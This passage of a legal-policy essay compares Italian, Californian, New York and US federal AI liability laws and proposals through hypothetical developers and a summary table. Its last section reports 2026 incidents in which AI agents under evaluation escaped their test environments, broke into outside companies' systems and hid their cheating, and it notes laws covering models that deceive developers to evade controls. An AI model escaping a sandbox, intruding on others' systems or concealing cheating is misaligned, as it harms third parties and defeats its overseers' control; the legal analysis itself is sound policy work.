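The limit to high-risk systems leaves a serious gap for catastrophic risk. Italy takes the term from the European Union's AI Act, which applies it to certain safety components of regulated products and to a list of sensitive uses, including critical infrastructure, education and policing. Rinaldini notes that an ordinary company may be running a high-risk system if it uses AI to screen job applicants. A general-purpose model that could help someone make a biological weapon is not high-risk merely because it is powerful. The AI Act has separate rules for such models, and the European Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide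 turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking them. For the largest companies, that is far more than Italy's fine, but it carries no prison sentence.

B's leaders would have two good arguments even if its system counted as high-risk. They could say that a 1% chance of disaster is not a concrete danger, and the explanatory report sets no minimum likelihood. They could also say that the danger did not come from anything they left out. Tests do not prevent faults, and the prosecutor might be unable to show that the omitted tests would have found any.

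In July, industry representatives asked the Italian parliament to revise the draft, objecting that it exposed everyone involved with a high-risk system to prosecution, from designers to users. The final version has a separate rule for professional users who intentionally leave out human oversight. Rinaldini approves of requiring concrete danger, because it keeps minor breaches out of the criminal courts, but she worries about the rule on gross negligence. Technical standards for AI change quickly, and even a careful developer may not foresee how a complex system will behave. She fears that if judges read the rule too broadly, they will in effect punish people without fault and drive the most cautious companies out of the market.

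The decree takes effect only after the government publishes it in the official gazette. When Rinaldini wrote, the government had not yet published it, and the complete final text was not available.

### American penalties for breaking safety rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and report certain safety incidents to the state. A developer breaks the law by failing to publish or report, by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or by not following its own framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

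None of these violations requires harm. If A and B had both promised in their frameworks to run the tests, both would owe the same penalty for skipping them. SB 53 also reduces the unfairness of holding a company to a promise its rivals never made, since every large developer must publish a framework. But each developer decides what its framework promises, so a cautious company can still expose itself to more liability than a careless one. The penalty is also small, since a developer that saved $500 million by skipping tests would pay $1 million for one violation.

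New York came closer to forbidding B's release directly. The RAISE Act, as its legislature passed it in June 2025, banned deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on condition of amendments, which removed the ban and brought the rest close to California's law. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect in January 2027.

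Under SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, the attorney general could have sought a penalty for a violation that caused any death, injury or damage to property, or that constituted "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. Some press coverage said that developers would be liable only if their system caused mass casualties or $500 million in damage, but those thresholds came from the bill's definition of "critical harm", which developers would have had to take reasonable care to avoid.

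The bill's maximum penalty was the same whether the violation killed someone or only threatened to, so it set no fixed discount for violations that caused no harm. B's lawyers would have argued that a 1% chance of disaster is not "imminent". Prosecutors face the same difficulty under American environmental law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, S. 2938, would forbid anyone to deploy an advanced AI system without complying with a federal evaluation programme. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of violation. At the minimum rate, a developer that saved $500 million by not complying would have to be in violation for 500 days before the fines equalled the saving, so a court would have to set the daily fine well above the minimum to deter it.

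### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The harshest proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. It also counts AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The proposal would ban developing or deploying either kind. A person who broke the ban, or attempted to, would face up to 20 years in prison, and a company would face the "corporate death penalty", presumably dissolution.

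The bill would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would cover systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, a tenth of California's threshold. After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), they would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before deploying it publicly.

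B would break these rules by releasing its system without approval, and a prosecutor would not have to show that the system could have hurt anyone. The 20-year maximum matches the federal maximum for attempted murder. Involuntary manslaughter carries at most eight years under federal law, so a developer could face a longer sentence for an unauthorized system that harmed nobody than for recklessly killing someone. Cappelletti (2026) says in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the 20-year maximum applies "in some cases", so breaching the approval rules may carry a shorter sentence than building superintelligence.

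Sanders and Casar compare the sentence to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act punishes people for making or attempting to make such a weapon even if nobody is hurt. The sentence is 25 years to life, but it must be life if someone dies as a result. Nuclear law therefore allows a lower sentence when nobody dies, while the sponsors' summary mentions no higher sentence if a forbidden AI system kills people. Another weakness of the comparison is that a private person has no lawful use for a nuclear weapon, whereas a very capable AI system could do a lot of useful work.

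In the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen objects that the bill would punish current AI for what future AI might do. The bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and one that concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call also mentions deceiving humans and helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Schlangen points out that the sponsors' press release attributed some of these abilities to models already in use, which would make those models illegal.

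The sponsors could answer that the bill is meant to stop the companies now. Sanders told reporters that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. His office, announcing the plan earlier that month, described a ban on "systems that humanity cannot fully control". But the bill's list of traits also covers systems that can help with AI research, and such a system might be entirely under its owner's control. The objection is much weaker for traits that are dangerous in themselves than for research ability. A model that helps people make biological weapons, for example, threatens lives today.

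Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. A company that trains a larger model, knowing it may be able to deceive people, is arguably reckless about creating a forbidden system. On that reading, nearly every large training run would be a crime unless the new department had approved it.

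Like heavy penalties for near misses, the ban on possession would discourage testing, because a company that finds a forbidden trait then knows it possesses an illegal system. Legislators could protect a developer that promptly reports the trait and stops using the system, since the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities.

The bill, S. 5493, has not passed either chamber and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both pass it first. Cappelletti considers it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar said that a shorter bill, limited to AI that builds better AI, should be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republican support.

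### Testing the laws on the 2026 intrusions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating with reduced safeguards escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and at least one other company. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) says the agents were looking for answers to their assignment and tried to hide their cheating. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had missed, and Meta disclosed a similar case. The damage was limited, but the same abilities could do far more harm in a hospital network or a power grid.

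Hugging Face formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage instead of suing. Slabe considers this a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Without a lawsuit, no one would have claimed Weil's punitive damages, even though the agents had harmed someone.

| Law or proposal | What triggers a penalty | Would it reach B? | Would it reach a developer whose agents broke into outside systems? |
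|---|---|---|---|
| Slabe's offence (proposed) | Harm above a threshold | No | Only if the threshold is low |
| Italy's article 437-bis (approved) | Concrete danger | Only if the system is high-risk | Probably not |
| SB 53, California (in force) | Breaking a reporting duty or the developer's own framework | If B broke its framework | If the developer broke its framework |
| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Mostly the same as SB 53 | Much as under SB 53 | Not in force at the time |
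| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | A breach that causes harm or an imminent risk | Uncertain | If a breach led to the damage |
| S. 2938 (proposed) | Avoiding federal evaluation | If B avoided it | If the developer avoided it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (proposed) | Building or using a forbidden system | Yes | Yes |

Slabe wrote his proposal in response to these incidents, and it fits them in two ways. The prosecutor would not have to identify a person who intended the break-in, and internal use counts as deployment. But whether the offence applied would depend on its harm threshold. If the statute required deaths or hundreds of millions of dollars in damage, it would not cover the developers. It would also exclude near misses, although Slabe asks how many near misses people will tolerate. If the statute counted the cost of repairing a company's systems, a court could examine why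 the test environment was open to the internet, and the developer would have to prove that its precautions were reasonable.

The Italian offense covers design and training, so it can apply to a system that the developer has not released. But a general-purpose model under evaluation is unlikely to be high-risk in the legal sense, and breaking into a technology company's servers does not obviously endanger anyone's life. The offense could have applied if the agents had entered a hospital's systems, even if they had altered nothing.

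Most of the incidents that California requires developers to report involve death or injury. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Slabe cites an analysis by Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that arguably none of the new state laws required a report of the Hugging Face intrusion. A prosecutor might do better by comparing the developer's published framework with how it ran the test. If the framework promised a sealed environment and the developer left it open, that would be a violation whether or not any agent got out.

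The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply most easily to these developers, because it lists both hacking and deception. They would be guilty of possessing such agents before the tests began. A company that ran equally capable agents in a properly sealed environment would be just as guilty, although even critics of the outcome discount would have reason to treat it more leniently because it took more care.

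State officials have used consumer-protection law. Fifteen states demanded records and tighter controls from OpenAI, and Alabama subpoenaed the company on 24 August. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act, introduced by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits. Slabe welcomes the bill but says reporting rules cannot mark conduct as wrongful. Such rules could still help a prosecutor, because a developer that has reported one intrusion can hardly claim after another that it did not know its test environments might leak.
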